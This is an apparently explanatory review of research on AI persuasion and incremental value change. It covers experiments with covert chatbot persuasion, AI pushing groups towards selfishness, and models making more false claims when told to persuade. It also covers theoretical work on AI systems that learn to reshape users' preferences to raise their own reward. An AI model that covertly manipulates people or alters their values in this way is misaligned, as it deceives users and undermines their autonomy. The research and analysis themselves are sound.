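In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which the persuader did know where each person stood before every attempt. They recruited 1,283 people to play a game in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens, worth real money, and decided how many to give to a common pool. If the group gave an average of at least 6 each, the players kept their remaining tokens from that round. If it gave less, they had an 80 per cent chance of losing them all.

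In some groups, each player chose an amount to give, talked to an AI for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final decision. The AI had access to the player's choice and what they had given in earlier rounds. It encouraged some groups to give more and others to give less, and in half of these groups it also adapted its arguments to how cooperative the player was.

| What the AI encouraged | Average contribution | Rounds in which the group gave enough, out of five |
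|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.30 | 3.75 |
| Giving more | 6.62 | 4.29 |
| Giving more, with adapted arguments | 6.57 | 4.20 |
| Giving less | 5.62 | 2.54 |
| Giving less, with adapted arguments | 5.41 | 2.04 |

Encouragement to give more worked in the first round. Its advantage over the control groups then faded, even though the AI repeated its case in every round. Encouragement to give less had a larger effect that remained significant until the end. Møller and colleagues worry that AI may entrench selfish behaviour more easily than cooperation.

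The rules of the game may explain much of the difference. Groups without an AI already gave more than the 6 tokens they needed, so once a group was succeeding, its members had little reason to give more. They had far more room to give less, and doing so left them with more money as long as others made up the shortfall. Players who saw the total fall may also have cut their own contributions because they expected the group to fail.

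The AI also usually suggested giving either one token more or two or three tokens less. The effects of the small requests did not add up over five rounds, and the larger requests had the more lasting effect. This is the opposite of what a supporter of small steps would hope for, but the size of the request varied with its direction, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. All five rounds also took place in one sitting, so the results provide little evidence about whether a shift lasts for days or weeks.

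### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues covers the longest period. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the persuasion began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued with some of them about universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. It took the opposite side from each person. The researchers told it to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally.

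After eight weeks, these people's attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations compared with those of people who used an ordinary version. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued about basic income shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew over time.

This is weaker evidence against accumulation than it looks, because most people received very little persuasion. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of their conversations, and 40 per cent of them never came across it. After five weeks, only a third had encountered it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. On average, the chatbot raised it in three conversations with each opponent of the policy and in fewer than two with each supporter.

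Two further results do bear on accumulation. People whose earlier conversations suggested that there would be many openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their attitudes did not shift more. The timing also seemed to matter:

| People included | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Those with an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey | 0.099 |
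| Those with an opening in the seven days before it | 0.059 |
| Everyone | 0.034 |

This is roughly what would happen if each mention had a small effect that mostly faded within a week. Velez and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as causal, because people who happened to talk about jobs or money just before the survey may differ from the rest. They also planned to measure attitudes again four weeks later, which would have helped show whether any anchors had moved, but cancelled the follow-up because the first effect was so small.

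The chatbot's instructions also stayed the same for all eight weeks. It made the same kind of brief case each time, whatever the person had said about basic income before, so this was repetition rather than incremental persuasion.

A direct test would need at least three groups. The first would have ten conversations, each starting from the position the last one produced. The second would have ten conversations that all argued for the final position, and the third would have only one conversation. After the conversations ended, the researchers would measure everyone's views for several months. If the small steps had moved people's anchors, the first group would settle at a new position instead of drifting back, and would end up further from its starting point than the other two.

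## When acceptable steps lead to an unacceptable result

If small shifts last and add up, someone can agree to every step and still end up with values they would have rejected at the start. A person with values V0 might find a small change to V1 acceptable. They might then accept a change to V2 by the standards of V1, and so on up to Vn, even though they would have refused Vn when they held V0.

Acceptable steps can't lead to an unacceptable result for a well-informed person with consistent, fixed values. If they prefer B to A and C to B, they also prefer C to A, however many steps there are. In incremental persuasion, the person judges each step by a slightly different set of values, so they can consent to every change without consenting to the overall result.

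### Gandhi and the pills

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the problem in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that will turn him into a murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He would hardly be any different, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

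The original Gandhi might decide to stop at five pills because he can't be sure of remaining a pacifist beyond that. But when he considers a sixth, he has only 95 per cent of his original reluctance, and 90 per cent seems fine to him. If he is always comfortable with losing another five points, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people.

Suppose the original Gandhi expects his later selves to think no further ahead than the next five pills. He is then choosing between no pills and all hundred, so he should refuse the first one, even though it would be a good deal by itself. Alexander finds this odd, since a Gandhi with 99 per cent of his reluctance would behave almost exactly like the original. He suggests a fixed limit instead, such as five pills. The limit has to be enforced, because the Gandhi who reaches it will want to move it to ten. The original Gandhi could swear an oath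 to stop at five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth.

The later Gandhis might be far-sighted too. Suppose there are 100 pills, and each Gandhi would like to take up to five more but would rather take none than six or more. If they all know this, they can work backwards from the end:

- A Gandhi who has taken 95 pills will go on to 100.
- A Gandhi who has taken 94 sees that one more pill will lead to 100, which is six away, so he stops.
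- A Gandhi who has taken between 89 and 93 can safely continue, because he knows he will stop at 94.
- A Gandhi who has taken 88 would also end up at 94, which is six away, so he stops.

The stopping points therefore come every six pills, after 94, 88, 82 and so on down to 4. The original Gandhi can take four pills, keep $4 million and trust himself, without an oath, to refuse the fifth. But if there were only 96 pills, the stopping points would run from 90 down to 0, and he should refuse the first pill.

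Whether the first step is safe therefore depends on how many more will follow and how far ahead the person's later selves will think. Someone facing a patient persuader usually knows neither, and may not realise that the steps form a series.

### Tastes that adapt to what a person has

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker studies a more general version of the problem in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013). He asks whether a person who would refuse to jump from A to B could get there by smaller steps, each an improvement by the tastes they have at the time. He assumes that people's tastes gradually adjust to what they consume. He calls preferences adaptive if a person who prefers B while used to A still prefers B once they are used to B. For example, someone with adaptive preferences who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris would still prefer Paris after moving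 there.

For a simple numerical example, take someone who eats meat at every dinner and is considering vegetarian ones. Out of every ten dinners, each vegetarian one is worth 3 points to them, because it is cheaper and healthier. But they dislike change, and a change of *d* dinners from what they are used to costs *d*² points:

| Vegetarian dinners they are used to | Number on offer | Value gained or lost | Cost of the change | Total | Decision |
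|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +30 | 100 | −70 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | +3 | 1 | +2 | Accept |
| 9 | 10 | +3 | 1 | +2 | Accept |
| 10 | 9 | −3 | 1 | −4 | Refuse |
| 10 | 0 | −30 | 100 | −130 | Refuse |

The meat-eater would refuse to become a vegetarian overnight, but would accept ten small changes that led to the same result, seeing each one as an improvement. Once vegetarian, they would refuse to go back to eating meat, whether at once or gradually.

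Von Weizsäcker uses this asymmetry to define progress. He proves that if preferences are adaptive and meet some further conditions, a series of improvements can never lead back to where it began. One condition is that people always prefer having more of everything. In a later article, *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), he also states the converse, that if no series of improvements leads back to where it began, preferences must be adaptive.

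He gives an example to show why the further conditions are necessary:

| What the person is used to | Their ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

These preferences are adaptive, but the person will move from A to B, then to C, then back to A, and think each move is an improvement. An earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005), also describes "anti-adaptive" tastes, which make people value something less once they have it. Someone who likes change for its own sake could keep cycling through the same options without ever being better off.

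But a series of improvements that never goes in a circle can still end somewhere bad. If the dinners were evenings at a casino, each worth 3 points of excitement, the arithmetic would be the same. To conclude that a series of improvements makes people better off, von Weizsäcker assumes that they would choose it over no change, even knowing that their tastes will change along the way. He considers this a mild assumption, and for dinners it probably is. Gandhi would reject it, because he cares about what kind of person he becomes. The theory therefore seems better suited to tastes than to values.

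The philosopher Jon Elster is more suspicious of preferences that adapt. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster argues that people often stop wanting what they can't have without noticing the change, so their contentment is poor evidence that they are well off. He distinguishes this from deliberately changing one's desires, as when someone who can't afford to travel sets out to enjoy staying at home. His argument suggests that a persuader could change what people want by first taking away their options. For example, a recruit who has lost touch with old friends may come to think those friends were never worth much.

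### Whose values should judge the result

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a well-known case that favours the earlier self. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit vast estates. He wants to give the land to the peasants but knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give it away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks her himself, and in middle age he asks her to consent.

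His wife has good reason to keep her promise. The young man foresaw this request, and the promise would have been pointless if his older self could release her from it. He also told her that his ideals were essential to who he was, and that if he lost them she should think that he no longer existed. She may therefore feel that the young man, the only person who could release her, is gone.

Her decision seems less appealing if the politics are different. Suppose Derek Black, at eighteen, had signed a similar document promising a future inheritance to the white nationalist movement, and a relative had promised never to let Black revoke it. Few people would want the relative to keep that promise. Perhaps we side with the young Russian because we admire his ideals rather than because they came first.

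Giving the earlier self a veto would also prevent a lot of ordinary growth. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who try to acquire a value they don't yet have. A student who is bored by classical music may take a class in it because they suspect it is worth caring about. They can't fully appreciate the reason for taking the class until they have come to value the music. If only their present values counted, they should probably spend the time on something else.

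L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that having a child can teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way, and can also change what they care about. Someone who puts their career first may be horrified to hear that they will one day turn down a promotion to be home by five, but as a parent they may be glad to do it. If the earlier self could block every change it found horrifying, this person could never have children.

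A defender of the earlier self could limit the veto to changes the person would reject after learning all the relevant facts and thinking carefully. Callard's student could then take the class, since the student wants to change. But Paul argues that a prospective parent can't get all the relevant information in advance, however carefully they think. And Black, when young, might well have vetoed leaving the movement even after careful thought.

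The later self has the advantage of having lived both ways. Von Weizsäcker is probably the later self's best defender. He notes that Prussian kings struggled to get their subjects to eat potatoes, but the subjects preferred potatoes once they were used to them. He also defends entrepreneurs who introduce products that most people would have voted against but later come to like.

But if the later self decides whether the change was acceptable, any persuader who succeeds completely will be justified, because people are less likely to complain the more thoroughly a persuader changes them. The murderous Gandhi has no regrets, and a perfectly indoctrinated prisoner would thank the captors.

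We could avoid choosing between the two selves by judging how the change came about, which doesn't require deciding whether the new values are good. Nora Ammann, who works on value change in AI alignment, defends this approach. In one example, Daniel suspects he is missing something about jazz, listens to it for several weeks and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz too, but only after joining a cult that worships it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't, because Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point.

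Gandhi is a difficult case for Ammann's approach. Nobody forces him to take the pills, and he can stop whenever he likes, but each pill makes him less likely to want to, so his freedom to stop gives him little protection. A better test would also check whether the person still cares about what would have made them stop. Ammann offers the approach as a starting point and accepts that self-direction can't settle every case.

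### Honest steps towards a hidden goal

Suppose Ruth, a nurse, puts her family well ahead of her career. A friend wants her to take a job abroad for two years and leave her children with their father. The friend knows that Ruth would end the conversation if he suggested it, so he makes one smaller point at a time over six months. He points out that her hospital underpays her, then that her children are more independent than she thinks, and later that she used to be more ambitious. Each point is true, and Ruth agrees after checking it. By the end of the six months, she is seriously considering the job and looking at flights.

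If manipulation means bypassing someone's reasoning or exploiting a weakness, none of these conversations seems manipulative. The plan as a whole may still be manipulative.

In *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. In another article, they argue that true information can be manipulative too. In their example, you love martinis but worry about your weight, and your friends secretly agree to share articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You decide not to drink. You may be better off, but your friends have manipulated you, because you didn't know they were steering your decision.

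Ruth doesn't know about her friend's plan either, so his influence is covert. (Black, by contrast, almost certainly knew that Allison Gornik disagreed with white nationalism.) It is less clear that the friend exploits a weakness. Adjusting to small changes is a normal part of learning, and people need it. But it becomes a weakness if he is counting on Ruth to gradually lose the concern for her family that would have made her refuse.

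Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks manipulation can happen in the open. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he discusses a father who doesn't want his adult daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels, although her father has hidden nothing. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the victim noticed. Ruth might discover the plan from an email sent to her by mistake, but that wouldn't change what her friend had been trying to do.

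On Klenk's account, people act manipulatively when they try to get someone to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. Ruth's friend is manipulative if he would have used flattery just as readily as true arguments. If he wants her to understand the reasons for each smaller conclusion, he isn't manipulating her into accepting those. But his real goal is to get her to move abroad, and he has avoided letting her weigh the reasons for that.

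| Account | One honest step | The whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation gets round reasoning or exploits a weakness | Not manipulation | Manipulation if hiding the goal stops Ruth from considering something important |
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Hidden, but may not exploit any weakness | Manipulation if the friend relies on her values changing |
| Klenk: not caring whether the method reveals reasons | Depends on why the friend chose the argument | Manipulation if he doesn't care whether she sees reasons for moving |

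The plan should be judged as a whole because whether a step is worth taking can depend on the steps that follow. Gandhi's first pill is a good deal if he will take only four and a terrible one if he will take a hundred, so he needs to know how many will follow. Ruth also needs to know where the conversations are heading before she can decide whether to have them. Everything the friend says is true, but he hides where the conversations are heading, which matters at every step.

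Persuaders don't have to announce every hope. A teacher who wants a class to love poetry can start with song lyrics without explaining the plan, because few pupils would object if they found out. But Ruth's friend hides the goal because Ruth would refuse to start if she knew it.

These tests are harder to apply to an AI system, which may not have a plan or care about anything. In Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024), Klenk warns that generative AI may manipulate people even if nobody intends it to. A system trained only to get results seems to fit his account well, since its training doesn't favour methods that help people see their reasons.

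### What an AI should aim for if it can change what people want

An AI system that tries to give people what they want also has to deal with disagreement between their earlier and later selves. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her health worries instead of encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up satisfied with a result that would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

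Researchers usually represent what a person wants with a single reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. Carroll and colleagues use several, one for each state of mind the person could be in, and let the AI's actions move the person between these states. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

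Using Bob's original scores would prevent this, but only if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will try to keep him one, and will even convert him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an AI and find a problem with each:

| What the AI aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The highest scores from the person at each moment | It may turn them into someone who is easier to please |
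| The highest score from the person they finally become | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| The highest score from the person they were at the start | It may lock in their old preferences, or make their later self miserable |
| The highest scores from the person they would have become without the AI | It can't help them improve beyond that, and may still influence them badly |
| The highest scores at each moment, without altering how their preferences would have changed | It may be able to do almost nothing |
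| The highest score for the next moment only | It may still use quick tricks such as clickbait, and is less capable |
| The highest score from one "correct" version of the person | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
| A result at least as good as doing nothing, according to every version of the person | Doing nothing may be the only option |

The third goal can fail, as an example adapted from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this original ambition will push him into writing poetry, which he will then hate. The AI will keep encouraging him even though he scores every further step of his life as a poet at −10.

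A common way of training chatbots is closest to the second goal. People compare finished responses, and training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can encourage a model to win people over by any means available, including flattery, a confident tone and leaving things out.

The last goal in the table, their own proposal, offers the most protection. An AI following it would never give Gandhi the pills, because the original Gandhi would object to the result. But it also couldn't do what Gornik did, because Black, while still speaking for white nationalism, would have objected to the result. The AI could only leave Bob alone.

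Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers could apply to exercise. Bob might score his first month of exercise at −100 and every later month at +100, and most people would then want the AI to encourage him. No rule based only on the scores can distinguish exercise from conspiracy theories. A rule that does so must also consider something else, such as what the change involves or how the AI brings it about. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that their model cannot directly represent how Bob feels about being changed.

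They conclude that developers will have to choose between an AI that is often too cautious to help and one that has to make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

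## AI and human persuaders in a single conversation

In Carroll and colleagues' example, the AI always succeeds in turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but real AI systems often fail to change people's minds, and so do people. Researchers have usually compared the two in single conversations lasting a few minutes, in which participants rate an opinion, talk to a person or an AI, and then rate the opinion again. On average, the comparisons up to early 2025 found AI and people about equally persuasive. In the largest comparison since then, AI was more persuasive than every group of people tested.

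### From a draw to an advantage

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators had similar effects on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, though AI did worse at changing what people intended to do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered only the kind of AI behind current chatbots. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, the average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was almost zero (*g* = 0.02).

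That average is now out of date, because the search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven came from single written messages. The results also varied a lot, and chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation.

One of the seven studies was *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers matched 900 Americans with either GPT-4 or another participant for a ten-minute debate on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants defended a randomly chosen side, and the researchers measured whether their opinions moved towards their opponent's side. Some opponents, both human and AI, received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

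When GPT-4 had these facts, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than in debates between people who did not have them. This means that when GPT-4 and people were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64 per cent of the time. Neither GPT-4 without the facts nor people with them differed significantly in persuasiveness from people without them.

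Salvi and colleagues first concluded that personal data had made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the data was not significant (*P* = 0.07). The comparison with people still holds. But in every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to end up more convinced of the side they had been defending, so the AI's advantage came partly from avoiding that shift.

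Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a financial reason to try harder. Participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had the same task:

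| Answer the persuader argued for | Correct answers with no persuader | With a human persuader | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| The wrong one | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude helped people more than human persuaders did when it argued for right answers, but it also misled them more when it argued for wrong ones. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was significantly more persuasive than the same human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

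Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 percentage points and falling by about one point with each question, while the human persuaders did not become less persuasive. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers followed its later advice 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. An AI that is caught being wrong can therefore lose credibility within minutes, which could undermine a long series of persuasive steps.

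### Debaters and canvassers

The human persuaders in the quiz wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, so they weren't very strong competition. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people who were much better at persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

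| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then used more facts, but their persuasiveness did not rise significantly (1.0 point), and the AI still led by 4.1 points. No individual persuader in any group did reliably better than the AI.

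The AI was also better at persuading people to give away a small amount of money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave participants a £1 bonus that they could donate to the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

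Some of the experiment's rules held the human persuaders back. The persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, as someone texting voters for a campaign could. The canvassers were presumably also more used to speaking than typing.

Most voters will never talk to a champion debater, so advertising may be a more realistic comparison. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared four models from 2025 with a 30-to-60-second video that argued for letting unauthorised immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. Some of that difference may reflect the extra time people spent with the chatbots, because a seven-turn conversation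 takes longer than a short video. An earlier study with an older model had found no significant difference between AI and advertisements.

### More facts, faster

The AI in the debating experiment wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

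The restriction also cut the number of factual claims the AI made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. But the restriction changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, so its effect can't be attributed to the number of claims alone.

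If making more claims does help an AI persuade people, it could be because each claim persuades them a little more, or because a longer list is more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. The AI would then be bypassing their reasoning, even if everything it wrote was true.

An earlier and larger project looked at what makes some AI systems more persuasive than others. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and the newest models were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3. The researchers compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

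| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for the initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Sending the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models only) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

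The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size. They differ in post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape how a model responds. Post-training can therefore matter more than a tenfold increase in computing power. The third method in the table made a small, publicly downloadable model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a company can't prevent others from getting this ability by restricting its own best model.

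Telling a model to use deep canvassing worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive. This is surprising, since exchanging stories worked better than arguments for Kalla and Broockman's canvassers. But the canvassers were trying to reduce prejudice rather than change opinions on hundreds of policies, and an AI has no life of its own to tell stories about.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, also found that facts mattered most. Their chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. The chatbots changed candidate preference more than video advertisements usually do. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbots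 from using facts and evidence. In another test, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a chatbot raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points. People may have been easier to persuade on this issue because fewer had a party loyalty to defend.

Instructions to use facts don't make every model more persuasive. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the prompt from the 2025 British experiments, it became less persuasive, with an effect of 12.7 percentage points instead of 17.1.

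These findings fit poorly with the idea that AI will succeed by taking small steps. The most persuasive systems argued openly for the whole position and gave as many supporting facts as they could. In the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of the people who began by opposing a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people. Like Hovland and Pritzker's participants, these opponents could be moved by a message some way from their own view. An AI that made one brief point at a time would lose much of its advantage over trained debaters. It might still do better than most people, since the AI limited to human speed and length was about twice as persuasive as the ordinary online workers.

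### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 British experiments, 81 per cent of the AI's claims were rated accurate when fact-checked, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent.

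The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of good ones. Lin and colleagues also found that in all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the political right.

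Participants in the 2026 experiments were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). The quiz takers who learned to distrust Claude had an advantage because they already knew some of the answers, but few people know enough about British housing policy to catch a false statistic.

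Even a persuader who says nothing false, like Ruth's friend, can present an unfair case. David Rand, who worked on both large 2025 studies, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that true claims can mislead by omission.

### Knowing the person, and talking to them

The evidence is mixed on whether AI persuades better by tailoring its arguments to each individual, as many people fear. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found, across studies with 1,788 people in total, that messages from ChatGPT had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. But in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) report that adapting political messages to people's age, sex and other demographic details did not make them more persuasive. The two teams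 agree that this result doesn't settle the matter, since other models or other kinds of personal information might work better.

The 2025 British experiments were large enough to detect a very small benefit from tailoring messages to the person. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving models the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it, and also trained models on this information together with demographic and political details. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point.

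These experiments measure only how much a chatbot benefits from extra information about someone at the start, since even a chatbot that starts with none can respond to what the person tells it during the conversation. They don't show what an AI could do with detailed knowledge of someone's fears, friendships and past decisions.

Whether conversation itself helps is also disputed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used GPT-4 in two experiments with 3,681 Americans in May 2024, one about immigration and the other about politics in schools. They compared four approaches:

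- a single general message
- a single message adapted to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI asked questions to bring out the person's own reasons for changing their mind

Most of these shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the adapted message nor the conversations were clearly more effective than the general message. The interview was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. The interview's result is particularly relevant to incremental persuasion because it was the closest of the four to Allison Gornik's patient questioning of Derek Black. The comparison is limited, though, because the AI had six turns and Gornik had a year or two.

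In the 2025 British experiments, by contrast, conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than a written message with GPT-4o, and 52 per cent more with GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues should have been able to detect differences of that size, which were about three or four points. The amount of information may again explain why the results differ. The British participants either read a 200-word message or had a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, so the AI could include many more facts in the conversation. In the American experiments, the main arguments were much the same in all four conditions. If the amount of information is what matters, a long enough written message might work as well as a conversation, but neither team tested this.

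### What was left months later

Three of the projects contacted participants again:

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the AI's effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (GPT-4o) | One month | 36 to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | More than a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Five to ten months | 14% |

The middle figure comes from a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the 2026 follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead over people had shrunk to 1.5 points. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI or a canvasser no longer gave more of it than the control group did.

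Together, the follow-ups suggest that the shifts in opinion did not fade at a steady rate. If 40 per cent of a shift survived each month, only about 1 per cent would be left after five months, and even less after ten. The estimate of 14 per cent is uncertain, but clearly higher. Perhaps most of the shift disappeared quickly and a small part stayed, as it would if the conversation had moved people's anchors slightly. This conclusion is tentative because the figures come from different people, models and issues.

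### What these comparisons leave out

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. They could leave the British conversations after two exchanges, but most stayed much longer, perhaps because they had signed up for a study and felt they should take it seriously. People who open a chatbot for another purpose, such as fixing a spreadsheet, may not want to spend 14 minutes discussing rail policy. In Velez and colleagues' study, an assistant's covert remarks during ordinary use had far less effect than an open argument.

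The voters in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). This warning could have put them on guard or made them listen more closely, so its effect on the results is unclear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier research focused mainly on public policy and on participants in the United States and Britain.

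The human persuaders in these experiments were also strangers. A person's friends might do much better, as Black's experience suggests, so an AI that beats a champion debater over 14 minutes may still be less persuasive than a close friend or relative.

The tested models are also dated, since even those in the 2026 experiments are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026. More recent models may be more persuasive, but in the 2025 experiments newer or larger models were not always better, and differences in post-training make it hard to predict a model's persuasiveness from its general ability.

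The most important gap in these studies is that none of them measured values. People rated policies and candidates, answered quiz questions or gave away part of a pound. Argyle and colleagues did check whether a change of opinion spread to other attitudes, by asking participants whether people on the other side of the issue were reasonable and deserved respect. On immigration, participants moved towards their opponents' position, but their respect for them did not increase. In the experiment about schools, respect did increase, but the AI had often argued directly for tolerance.

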